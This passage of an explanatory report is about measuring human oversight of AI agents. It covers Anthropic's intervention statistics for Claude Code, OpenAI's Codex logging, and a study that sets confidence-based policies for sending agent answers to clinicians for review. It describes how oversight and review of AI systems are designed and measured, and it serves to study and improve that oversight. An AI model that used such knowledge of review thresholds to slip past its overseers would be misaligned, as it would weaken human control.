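Two of Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring task results. Between August and December 2025, its staff's success rate on their hardest Claude Code tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Among business customers, users of the automatic check completed about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base. Neither figure isolates the effect of interventions, because the models also improved during those months and users who turned on the automatic check may already have been more productive.

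Results for single actions can't fill this gap. Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* and found that improving one part of an agent system often doesn't improve the final result.

Some of the necessary data already exists. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes logs of user requests, approval decisions and tool results, but gives no rates. A company running its own pipeline could link these records by task. A model provider often can't do this for its customers. For example, Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests from outside software belong to the same session, so it analyses those requests one action at a time.

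*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure human review per task. The study tested sixteen agents, each working alone, on past cases rather than in a live system. The agents answered audit questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and stated their confidence in each answer. The oversight policy could use that confidence to decide which answers to send to a clinician. The method looks for the cheapest policy that reaches a target success rate, then tests it on new cases.

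Two of the agents were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target accuracy of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. Ranking the two by accuracy alone would favour the agent that needs more human review.

Chatrath and colleagues could test many policies on the same saved runs because the review came after the agent had finished. They note that if an intervention changes what happens next, a team has to run or simulate each policy. This applies to most deferrals inside a pipeline. If a reviewer rejects the researcher's notes, the saved run does not contain the program that the coder would have written from the corrected version.
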